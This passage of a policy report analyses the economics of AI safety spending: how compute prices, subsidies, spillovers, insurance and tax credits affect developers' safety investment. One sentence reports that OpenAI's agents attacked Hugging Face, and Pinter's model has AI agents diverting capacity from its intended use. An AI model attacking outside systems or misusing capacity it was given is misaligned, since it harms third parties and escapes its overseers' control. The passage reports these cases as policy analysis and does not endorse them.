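If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). That is a rise if θ is below α/β and a fall if θ is above it. Jensen and colleagues find that the price of compute works the same way. When developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ exceeds α/β. (The paper's introduction words the condition the other way round, but its abstract and formal claim match the equation.)

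Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that the threshold for θ is 1, and developers quadruple both uses of compute. If θ is 1.5, safety falls by about 29% (a factor of 4^(−0.25)). If θ is 0.5, it rises by about 41% (a factor of 4^0.25). At the 49% yearly improvement in price-performance since 2023, compute would take about three and a half years to fall to a quarter of its current price. An order that makes chips 3% cheaper would change safety by less than 1% in either case.

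Developers would also change how they divide their compute. The table shows the model's solution for two identical developers when the price of compute falls to a quarter of its starting level. Each developer starts with a safety of 9 and would lose half the value of the prize in a disaster. These starting values are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| | θ = 1.5 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
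| Share of compute used for safety, before and after | 50%, then 58% | 33%, then 28% |
| Change in safety if the shares had stayed the same | −29% | +41% |
| Change in safety when developers choose new shares | −12% | +27% |
| Chance of a disaster, before and after | 19%, then 21% | 19%, then 15% |

When θ is 1.5, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely, even though developers use more compute for safety, both in total and as a share of all their compute. The larger share offsets more than half, but not all, of the fall in safety that cheaper compute would otherwise cause. A company's safety budget is therefore a poor guide to how safe its models are.

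Jensen and colleagues solved their model on a computer for many combinations of parameter values and kept the claims that held in every case they tried. They did not prove these claims mathematically.

### Subsidising one developer

A government could instead make compute cheaper for a single developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make the chance of a disaster as small as the government likes, provided that a disaster would leave the developers worse off. With a subsidy that large, rivals can barely compete, so the subsidised developer has little need to chase performance and can put its cheap compute into safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because rivals are still close enough to keep racing.

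The next table uses the same example with θ at 1.5, but only one of the two developers gets a discount.

| Discount for one developer | Its chance of winning | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 19.0% |
| 50% | 56% | 19.3% |
| 91% | 70% | 18.5% |
| 98.5% | 80% | 15.9% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 10.6% |

A moderate subsidy does little harm in this model, but even a very generous one brings little benefit, since making compute almost free cuts the risk by less than half. Other starting values would change these figures. A subsidy that large would also leave customers with one main supplier, and the model does not include the resulting harm to them.

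If one developer gets more performance from the same compute, which developer it is better to subsidise depends on θ. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and subsidising the stronger one widens its lead and pushes the weaker one to cut corners on safety. When θ is high, subsidising the stronger one is better because it then faces less competitive pressure from the weaker one. In Jensen and colleagues' example, where one developer is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price of compute, giving no subsidy is safest when θ is highest.

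### Helping the more careful developer

A government can sometimes make AI development safer by helping the less cautious developer. Jensen and colleagues examine this under two definitions of caution. In the first, the cautious developer believes that safety is hard to achieve and its rival believes that it is easy. Helping the cautious developer is safer if the rival is wildly overconfident and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the two disagree only moderately, helping the overconfident one can be safer.

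Under the second definition, the careful developer expects to lose more from a disaster. In one example where it expects to lose twice as much as its rival, subsidising the rival still gives a safer outcome at every value of θ shown, because the rival responds more strongly to competition. If the careful developer gets cheaper compute, the rival cuts safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up the difference. If the rival gets the subsidy, it feels less pressure and spends more on safety, while the careful developer keeps most of its standards even when it is behind. But when safety spending is ten times as productive and performance spending half as productive, subsidising the careful developer is better if θ is high enough.

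Some evidence from people supports the same conclusion. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants raced by choosing between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. Companies have boards, lawyers and reputations that the participants lacked, but they face similar pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

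Later models suggest that a careful developer can influence its rivals better by holding back than by getting stronger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that each put 50% of their compute into capability research, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. If one of them cuts its share to almost nothing, the other two slow to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule held all three to the same low share, the risk would fall to 6%. How rivals respond depends on how much of a developer's value comes from winning. When the prize is small compared with what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, a small cut by one makes the others speed up.

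A subsidy without conditions works against restraint because it makes the careful developer a more dangerous competitor. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheaper compute only if it commits to a level of safety.

### If the prize is not fixed

The result for very large subsidies assumes a fixed prize, so a subsidised developer that is far ahead gains little from a better model. Jensen and colleagues accept that their claim no longer strictly holds if better performance is valuable in itself. Real developers earn more when their models improve, so one with almost free compute would probably keep building more capable systems.

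*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the fixed prize with profits that rise with a firm's own capability and fall with its rival's. The two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety research and preparedness advance at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of them. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader slows down or pauses until safety catches up, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers choose only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's restraint.

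Fudenberg and Koh's model does not include a price for compute, but they find that restraint is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster relative to the top speed of development. Cheaper compute would therefore help if it sped up safety research more than capability research. Firms might still race, because racing remains a possible outcome even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

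### How many developers take part

Jensen and colleagues assume a fixed number of developers, although cheaper compute may let new ones enter. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can raise or lower existential risk, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level.

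According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources may make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because each firm can invest in both speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

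Cheaper compute gives each firm more resources, so this model predicts less risk in an industry of three or four developers if the critical number is higher than that. But cheaper compute also lowers the cost of entry, which could push the industry past the critical number. Rising training costs make entry harder at the very frontier. In Gan's model, where every developer brings its own compute, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. The levels depend on the assumed 75%, but the increase with more developers agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that fragmentation raises risk.

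### Researchers and customers

Compute is the only input in Jensen and colleagues' model, partly because, they argue, developers can add chips more easily than researchers when prices change. But safety work may depend more on skilled people than capability work does, in which case extra compute adds less to safety and α is lower. If α is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and β stays at 0.5, the threshold for θ falls from 1 to 0.4. With θ at 0.5, quadrupling both uses of compute then lowers safety by 7% instead of raising it by 41%.

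Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, goes further and assumes that safety knowledge depends on the share of compute that a developer gives to safety, not on the amount. Growth in total compute then speeds up capability research but doesn't add to safety knowledge unless the share rises. This is probably too pessimistic, since more chips should allow at least some more testing. But it draws attention to whether developers promise a share or an amount. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning very capable AI, spread over four years. If its total compute later quadrupled, the same amount would be 5% of the total.

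Developers also need compute to serve customers, which Jensen and colleagues leave out. Moving compute from customers to safety leaves the pace of capability research unchanged, while moving it from capability research slows progress at the frontier and gives safety work more time. In Gan's example, shifting compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%.

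### Safety gains that developers give back

Better safety methods can also encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's race model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed. But developers respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tries, this response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. A subsidy that made safety work cheaper could lose part of its effect in the same way, although most of the benefit remains in this example.

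Pinter finds a different kind of offset when firms pay to check what their AI agents do. If all firms check more but keep the same AI capacity, wages rise, which partly restores the agents' incentive to misuse capacity. Extra checking alone may therefore not make people better off. In Pinter's model, shifting a small amount of spending from capacity to checking does help, because it reduces the risk without reducing useful output.

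### How large θ might be

The sign of the main result depends on θ, and there are no good estimates of it. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety scores on some benchmarks improve with compute in a regular way, and that helpful and harmless language models scale similarly with size. If that means α and β are about equal, the threshold for θ is about 1, but this evidence doesn't show whether θ is above or below it.

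θ probably differs between kinds of harm. It can even be negative where customers refuse to buy an unsafe product, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies everyday failures such as toxic replies and unqualified legal advice from a travel company's chatbot. In that model, collecting more safety data lowers the cost of accidents without making the AI less useful, which corresponds to a θ near zero, and cheaper compute should then make products safer. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. A model that can find security flaws can do more damage as it improves, so θ could easily be above 1 there.

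Researchers could estimate θ by measuring how much more safety compute a developer needs to keep risk constant as its models improve. If α is 0.5 and performance doubles, θ is 0.5 if the developer needs twice as much safety compute, 1 if it needs four times as much, and 1.5 if it needs eight times as much. Developers could track this for failures that happen often, such as harmful answers in routine tests. For rare disasters, nobody can observe whether the risk has stayed constant, so an estimate would rest on the developers' judgement of how dangerous each model is.

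## Whether spillovers justify public money for safety

When a developer spends on capability, its rivals get free knowledge and, after a few years, cheaper chips. If outsiders gain more than they lose, the developer spends too little on capability, and the standard remedy is to subsidise that spending. A safety subsidy funds a different activity, so it needs a separate justification.

### Correcting each failure at its source

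Economists usually advise governments to correct a market failure at its source, and they call this advice the targeting principle. If a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, a tax on smoke gives the owner a reason to fit filters or to produce less. A tax on the factory's products gives the owner no reason to fit filters, and a subsidy for the laundry next door does not reduce the smoke.

The earlier rule for price changes, which multiplies each wedge by the change in quantity, leads to the same advice for AI:

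change in social value ≈ (wedge on safety × change in safety spending) + (wedge on capability × change in capability spending)

Suppose a subsidy leads developers to spend another $100 million on safety, and each dollar brings outsiders 50 cents of benefit that they don't pay for. Society gains $50 million. The effect of capability research on outsiders matters only if the subsidy also changes capability spending. Safety and capability teams compete for the same chips and researchers, so developers might cut capability spending by $40 million. If outsiders gain 44 cents per dollar of capability research, as they do from the average firm's research, the cut costs society $17.6 million and the total gain falls to $32.4 million. If unpriced risk turns that gain into a loss of 44 cents per dollar, the cut raises the total gain to $67.6 million.

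In this example, large benefits to rivals from capability research weaken the case for a safety subsidy. The taxes that fund the subsidy also discourage some work and investment. If the subsidy costs $100 million and raising that much causes $20 million of losses elsewhere, the gain falls from $32.4 million to $12.4 million.

Public money for safety therefore needs a different justification. Safety research may benefit people who did not pay for it, accidents may harm outsiders, or cheaper compute may lead rivals to do more of something risky.

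### Safety research as a public good

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this idea to AI in the Oxford-led paper *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025). Their examples of public goods include a stable climate and the eradication of a disease, which they contrast with club goods, such as satellite networks, that many people can use at once but the owner can restrict to members. They expect companies to do too little on safety and rely on one another's efforts, because each company pays the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit.

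Safety knowledge can be a club good, because a developer that finds a way to detect deceptive behaviour in its models can keep the method secret. Bystanders still benefit from the lower risk of an accident with that developer's models. If the developer publishes the method, bystanders also benefit from safer models at its rivals.

The gap between private and social value is probably widest for exploratory research. Suppose a project costs $50 million and has a one-in-five chance of success. Success would be worth $60 million to each of five developers and $500 million to everyone else.

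| Who decides | Value if the project succeeds | Expected value | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $60 million | $12 million | No |
| Five developers together | $300 million | $60 million | Yes |
| Society | $800 million | $160 million | Yes |

The five developers would fund this project if they could agree to share the cost, so a spillover does not always call for public money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that governments get them to agree by requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally with a mutual insurer that they own together. The insurer would have a reason to fund safety research, because all the developers that benefit would be its policyholders. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for an AI insurer, but his employer did not fund the paper.

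Trout accepts that an insurer would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its policyholders' current products. For example, if success were worth only $40 million to each of the five developers, together they would expect to gain $40 million and would turn the project down, even though it would be worth $140 million to society. He considers public grants essential for this kind of research.

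Trout's example of incremental work that companies fund readily is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Proposals for AI systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees are at the other extreme. He also points out that several branches of safety research, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, are only a few years old, so basic discoveries may still be within reach.

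Trout's evidence that developers neglect safety research is indirect. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% thought that safety research should have more or much more priority. When the question included biased AI as an example, the total stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that researchers consider catastrophic risks especially neglected. The survey measures opinions, which researchers could hold for reasons unrelated to spillovers. Lucking and colleagues measured how much rivals gain from one another's corporate research in general, but nobody seems to have done the same for safety research.

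Governments can fund safety without waiting for an international agreement. Blomquist and colleagues describe powerful states as a possible "privileged group", the economist Mancur Olson's term for those who gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. Suppose $4 billion of research lowered the world's expected losses by $20 billion. A country that would bear a quarter of those losses would gain $5 billion and could sensibly pay for all the research, while one that would bear a tenth would gain only $2 billion and would rather wait for someone else to pay. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers that act alone may also push one another to race.

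### Accidents that harm outsiders

A developer that had to pay for all the harm its systems do would weigh that harm against its profits. Legal liability is meant to make developers pay, but it works only if victims can prove what caused the harm and the developer can afford to compensate them.

Trout considered a sudden liability of $20 billion and concluded that the largest listed companies could pay it but that many AI start-ups might not. Anthropic had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A $20 billion claim would have taken nearly all of it, though Anthropic could probably have raised more from investors. No developer could pay for more than a small part of a $10 trillion disaster.

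Trout doubts that companies' inability to pay for accidents is the main problem. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because the race for market share matters more to them. If he is right, larger cash reserves would do little to improve safety.

Where liability fails, a government can pay developers to take precautions. This is a weaker remedy than liability, which encourages people both to take more care and to do less of the risky activity. A driver who has to pay for accidents drives more carefully and drives less. A subsidy for brakes makes each mile safer but also cheaper, so people may drive more.

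Harm to outsiders also explains underinvestment in safety that knowledge spillovers cannot. Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead. A rival that copied the monitoring method for free would still have to pay for the compute to run it. A developer that skimps on monitoring does so because it saves money while outsiders bear part of the risk. Publishing better methods would only partly solve that problem.

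### Cheaper compute for rivals

The risk from cheaper compute is the only one of these grounds based on spillovers from capability spending. Suppose rivals rent 1 billion chip-hours a year at $2.00 each, and a developer's large order eventually lowers that price by 3%. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, the rivals rent another 15 million hours a year. If each extra hour does $0.50 of unpriced harm, the extra harm is $7.5 million a year. The rivals also save $60 million a year on the hours they already rented. If that saving comes from lower production costs, society still gains overall.

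A charge of $0.50 per hour on compute, or rules on how developers use it, would address the risk at its source. Paying the first developer to make its own models safer doesn't reduce the risk from the rivals' extra hours of compute unless the rivals adopt the resulting methods, so the case for the payment depends on the spillovers from safety research.

More AI activity may not increase risk in the long run. Gan cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which faster technological progress can lower total risk if staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous. In that case, a charge on compute could do harm.

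### What developers spend on safety

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was about 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classifies work as capability work when it serves safety and capability equally.

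Anthropic has not published a dollar total for its safety spending, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. It spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If 6% of that went to safety, the cost was about $360 million in six months, or roughly $700 million a year. This estimate applies the share from a single week to the whole half-year, and some of the internal use was probably not research.

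It also leaves out salaries. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, according to Anthropic, some safety research relies more on people than on computing. Safety's share of compute may therefore understate the effort devoted to it. Neither figure shows whether the money bought exploratory research, routine testing or product improvements.

Other benchmarks are much higher. Besides OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20%, Gan notes that researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For Anthropic, a third of the $5.93 billion would be almost $2 billion in six months. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic suggests that other developers publish similar figures and expects its own to change if the industry agrees to slow down.

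Charitable spending on safety is also hard to count. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That sum covers medical research, jobs and community programmes as well as "AI resilience", which includes model safety, protection for young users and preparation for natural epidemics. In 2024 the foundation gave away only about $7.6 million, of which about $2 million went to an AI safety fund and a university grant for alignment research.

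### How much a society should spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimated in 2025 that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025). Any estimate of this kind depends on how likely a disaster is and how soon it could happen, how far spending would reduce the risk, and how much people value their lives compared with their income. A rough formula connects these parameters:

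share of income worth spending each year ≈ (risk × share of the risk removed × value of a life) / (years × income per person)

American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million or more, and US income per person is about $90,000. The table assumes the danger is spread over ten years and the disaster would kill everyone. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Jones's model.

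| Risk over ten years | Share of the risk that spending removes | Share of income worth spending each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 11% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 10% | 11% |

The formula counts only people alive today, so any concern for future generations would raise the results. It works best for small risks, because people cannot give up more than their whole income to avoid a large one.

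*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a much higher figure than Jones, at least 10% of consumption a year, even with risk estimates at the very bottom of AI experts' range. The calculation compares a future with risky AI to one in which a benign outcome is certain, so it gives the most people would pay to remove the risk completely. It does not show that any available research could remove it.

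Even a small reduction in risk could justify spending far more on safety than developers seem to. In a $30 trillion economy, the third row of the table comes to about $33 billion a year. If five developers each spent as much on safety compute as Anthropic appears to, the total would be about $3.5 billion.

The share of the risk that spending removes is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has measured it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus describes the returns on its own safety investments as unclear. If the number of qualified safety researchers cannot grow much within a year, most of a sudden increase in funding would also go to higher salaries, which are largely a transfer to researchers.

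Jones's 1% is also a total for society, so it does not determine who should receive the money or do the work. A government could spend it on independent research, inspections or defences against cyberattacks, or it could adopt rules that slow AI development, in which case the cost would be lost output. The estimate can therefore justify a large effort without justifying a payment to any developer.

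### When safety work also raises capability

Some safety methods make models more useful, and some require very capable models to work. Blomquist and colleagues call this entanglement and point out that it also makes safety research harder to share, because the results may spread capabilities with military uses. A subsidy could therefore speed up the activity that creates the risk.

The objection matters more for some projects than for others. If a project's safety results are worth $6 million to outsiders and the capability it adds creates $2 million of unpriced risk, a subsidy of up to $4 million is still justified. If the added risk is $8 million, no subsidy is justified. Monitoring AI agents and testing models for dangerous capabilities probably add less capability than new training methods do, so subsidising them is less risky.

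Cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but Gan notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, which would make inspection difficult. Gan also finds that a government loses little by fixing the safety share of compute before it knows how well safety research works, unless safety work also advances capability.

### When developers would do the work anyway

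Customers prefer reliable products, so developers already have good reasons to reduce common failures. Trout gives the example of "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact. These errors discourage banks and other cautious customers from using AI, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Several insurers have begun to cover ordinary failures of AI products, which gives developers a way to show customers that their products are reliable. A subsidy for this work would mostly pay for work that developers would do anyway.

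Preventing rare disasters brings developers less commercial reward than fixing common failures. A model that is slightly less likely to cause a catastrophe looks the same to customers, and any benefit to the developer may come long after the next funding round. Trout therefore expects competition to lead developers to work on common failures and neglect rare ones. Developers can still slow down despite competition. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026, about a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic saw no need to pause.

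### When subsidised firms expand

Public money for safety can free up a developer's own money for capability. Suppose a developer plans to spend $700 million on safety and the government gives it $100 million for that work. It can keep total safety spending at $700 million and put the $100 million it saves into a larger training run. Compute is especially easy to move. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic runs all its computing power as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split between uses.

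Extra spending may bring little benefit even when it reaches safety work. In Pinter's model, extra checks on AI agents prevent some diversion but also raise wages, which brings part of that diversion back, so more checking alone may not make people better off.

An example with made-up numbers shows why moving money works better. It starts with 100 units of capacity, of which agents divert 10.

| | Capacity | Extra spending on checks | Diverted | Useful |
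|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| More checks, same capacity | 100 | 2 | 8.5 | 91.5 |
| Money moved from capacity to checks | 98 | 2 | 8 | 90 |

In the second row, useful work rises by 1.5 units and pushes up wages, so diversion falls to 8.5 rather than 8. People are better off only if the extra useful work and the lower risk are together worth more than the 2 units spent on checks. In the third row, total spending and useful work stay the same, so nothing pushes wages up, and the lower risk is a gain with no offsetting loss.

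A subsidy for checks that doesn't limit capacity produces the outcome in the second row at best, and could do worse if the developer spends the money it saves on more capacity. A subsidy gets closer to the third row if the developer has to give up some capability spending in return, but that condition makes the subsidy less attractive to the developers that want to expand most.

### Other instruments

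A government that wants safer AI can choose among several instruments, and they correct different failures.

| Instrument | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Accidents that the developer can afford to pay for | Fails for disasters larger than the developer's assets |
| Shared insurer | Risks and research that all developers have in common | Unlikely to fund speculative research |
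| Minimum safety standards or compute shares | Precautions that save outsiders from harm | Regulators must tell safety work from other work |
| Charge on compute | Risk that grows with the total amount of AI activity | Falls on harmless uses as well as dangerous ones |
| Direct grants | Exploratory research whose results anyone can use | Outside researchers may lack access to the newest models |
| Subsidy or tax credit for developers | Research that only developers can do and that others can use | May pay for work already planned or free money for expansion |

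The American nuclear industry shows how a shared insurer can work. Reactor owners acted only after the serious accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they realised that one company's mistake could turn the public against them all. They founded a body to inspect one another's plants. Their mutual insurer requires owners to belong to this body and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, though he adds that federal regulators could still revoke licences and that the threat of stricter rules helped to keep the system going.

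A rule that sets a minimum share of compute for safety must also specify which other use to cut. Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research, to see which harms customers less for the same reduction in risk. In Gan's model, taking it from capability research harms them less if that research uses more than about 64% of a developer's compute. Gan reads one frontier developer's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73% of its compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests cutting capability research. A subsidy that doesn't specify which use to cut leaves the choice to the developer, which may prefer to cut whatever earns it least.

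A charge on compute directly addresses the risk from cheaper chips and also raises money. Gan notes that Jones ends his 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research. Anthropic's total compute bill was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, so a 5% charge would have raised about $450 million, more than the company's estimated spending on safety compute. But the charge would also make safety research and ordinary customer use more expensive. Pinter adds that if diverted capacity does more damage in one sector than in another, a charge could reduce total diversion without reducing the risk.

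Grants suit exploratory research because the government can require recipients to publish, and because universities are not competing to build more capable models and so would not spend the money on that. Some safety research, however, needs access to unreleased models and to the compute that developers use to train them. Paying developers makes most sense for that research, and only if they share the results. If a developer keeps a safety method to itself, the method does not make its rivals' models safer, and the knowledge spillover that justified the payment does not occur.

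## How a tax credit for safety spending would work

A tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a percentage of what it spends on a chosen activity. The United States gives one for research in general, so developers can already claim some public money for safety research. A credit aimed at safety would have to improve on the general credit without paying for work that developers plan to do anyway.

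### What US law already gives

Since 2025 companies in the United States can again deduct the full cost of domestic research in the year they spend the money, according to Mondaq's *CAMT Guidance Catches Up To R&D Relief*. At the 21% corporate tax rate, research that costs $100 then costs the company $79 after tax. If the research returns $110 a year later, the company keeps $86.90, a 10% return on its $79, which is the same return it would have earned with no tax. The deduction therefore removes the corporate tax on research but does not subsidise it.

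The subsidy comes from the federal research credit. Companies choose between two main versions, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) describes in detail:

- The regular credit is 20% of research spending above a base, which depends on the company's past sales. The base cannot be less than half of current spending, and nearly all firms are at that minimum. An extra dollar of research then raises the base by 50 cents, so it earns 10 cents.
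- The simplified credit is 14% of spending above half the company's average over the previous three years. An extra dollar earns 14 cents now, but it also raises the base for the next three years, which cuts its value to about 8 cents.

Both are incremental credits, which pay only for spending above a set base. The Congressional Research Service estimates that they are worth an average of 8.2 cents per extra dollar of research spending. It concludes that they target extra research no better than a flat credit on all research would.

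Neither version singles out safety. Two smaller research credits cover energy research and basic research at universities. The university credit, which few companies use, comes closest to helping exploratory safety work, since it pays 20% of a company's spending, above a base amount, on research with no specific commercial objective.

The rules on what counts as research also cover some kinds of safety work better than others. The work must involve experiments aimed at a new or improved product or process. Companies cannot claim for quality-control studies, social science or research done after commercial production starts. A new training method that makes a model less likely to deceive its users would probably qualify, but monitoring a model that customers already use might not.

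### OpenAI's two requests

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the government to extend Congress's much larger tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, AI servers and parts for the electricity grid. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued in a letter to the White House that this would lower the cost of capital and bring in private money. The credit is 35% of the investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025), so a $10 billion data centre would receive a credit of $3.5 billion.

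OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the request by saying that rebuilding American industry "will help everyone in our industry", Business Day (2025) reported. This spillover argument concerns cheaper infrastructure, not safety. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected and wrote to Altman in January 2026 to ask about the company's requests for taxpayer support (Warren, 2026).

Congress had not granted the request by November 2026. The credit still covered chip factories and their equipment, and projects that start construction after 31 December 2026 were not due to qualify, according to the libertarian Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*. The two senior members of the Senate Finance Committee supported an extension, and industry groups wanted Congress to extend and expand the credit. The Cato Institute wants it to expire and thinks most of the investment would have happened without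 it.

OpenAI's other request, in June 2026, concerned the research credit. Companies can claim the credit for computers they rent for research if they meet three conditions in a 1989 regulation. The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* lists them: someone else must own and operate the computer, it must be off the company's premises, and the company must not be its "primary user". The regulation was written when many customers shared one large machine. It doesn't define "primary user", but a company that uses more than half of a computer's time would probably be one.

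That is a problem for frontier developers, because they often rent whole clusters for their own use. OpenAI asked the Treasury to update the rule. The law professor Andrew Leahey supports the request in *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026). He suggests presuming that a company is buying a service if the provider owns and runs the equipment and bears the risk of the equipment losing value. The Treasury does not appear to have answered.

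A looser rule would make both safety and capability research cheaper. A developer that rents $10 billion of research compute a year would save $820 million if all of it newly qualified at the average rate of 8.2%. If the developer used 6% of that compute for safety, the share Anthropic reported for a week in July 2026, only about $49 million of the savings would be for safety work.

### Two proposals for a safety credit

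In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* sets three conditions:

- The developer must spend more on this research than it did in the previous year.
- It must publish its findings, except for details that would be dangerous to release.
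- It must maintain a public safety policy that covers matters such as risk assessment, security and what it does after an incident.

The credit would cover eight areas, including alignment, security, bias, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. The Treasury and the IRS would run it, and it would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

Axios reported that the group wanted Republicans to put the credit in that year's budget package, and suggested that a financial incentive would appeal to the party more than regulation. The package, which Congress passed in July 2025, restored the immediate deduction for research, but the Congressional Research Service lists no AI safety credit among the credits in force in February 2026.

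The law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), proposed a broader scheme that combines a credit for safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and a rule that recaptures tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. They start from the political objection that regulation would slow American companies and leave Chinese companies free to continue, and they argue that a tax incentive can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

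Under the recapture rule, a developer that claimed $20 million in credits and then released a model without proper tests could have to pay the money back. If the rule covered only safety credits, though, it would not affect a reckless developer that had never claimed any. It would be a much stronger deterrent if it also covered the ordinary research credit, which is worth billions of dollars a year to the largest companies. An earlier, harsher draft included tax penalties that would rise for developers that did not comply, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*.

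A tax credit for buyers of AI systems approved as secure would lead developers to compete for approval. With a 10% credit, a hospital that paid $1 million for an approved system would get $100,000 back. Somebody would have to decide which products are secure, and the credit would also encourage people to buy more AI.

The published descriptions of both proposals name no bill and no sponsor in Congress, and neither proposal has become law.

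### What the 25% credit would pay for

The 25% proposal is unclear about which spending earns the credit. Haykel, writing for the group in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, gives the example of a hypothetical developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and gets a $10 million credit, 25% of all its qualifying spending. Yet Haykel also says the aim is to reward new investment, not subsidise existing work.

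Suppose a developer raises its safety spending from $100 million to $101 million. If all its spending qualifies for a 25% credit once it exceeds the previous year's, the government pays $25.25 million for $1 million of extra safety work.

This version also rewards slow growth. A developer that raises safety spending from $100 million to $110 million and keeps it there for a second year gets a credit of $27.5 million in the first year and nothing in the second. If it instead spends $105 million and then $110 million, it gets $26.25 million and then $27.5 million, which is nearly twice the total credit for $5 million less safety spending.

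If only the increase qualifies, the same developer gets 25% of $1 million, or $0.25 million. That looks much better value, but the next year's base rises to $101 million. To keep spending at the new level the developer pays an extra $1 million every year, and it gets the $0.25 million only once. With a discount rate of 10%, $1 million a year for ever, starting now, is worth $11 million today. The credit therefore covers about 2.3 cents of each extra dollar. In general,

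lasting subsidy per dollar = c × r / (1 + r)

where c is the credit rate and r the discount rate. With c at 25% and r at 10%, the formula gives 2.3%.

Congress has made a similar mistake before. The first research credit, in 1981, paid 25% of a company's spending above its average over the previous three years. Each extra dollar therefore raised the base by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which reduced later credits. At a 10% discount rate, the credit was worth about 4.3 cents per extra dollar spent. Critics pointed out the problem, and Congress changed the formula in 1989.

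The table compares several designs for a developer that spent $100 million in each of the past three years and now spends $101 million.

| Design | Credit this year | Lasting subsidy per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
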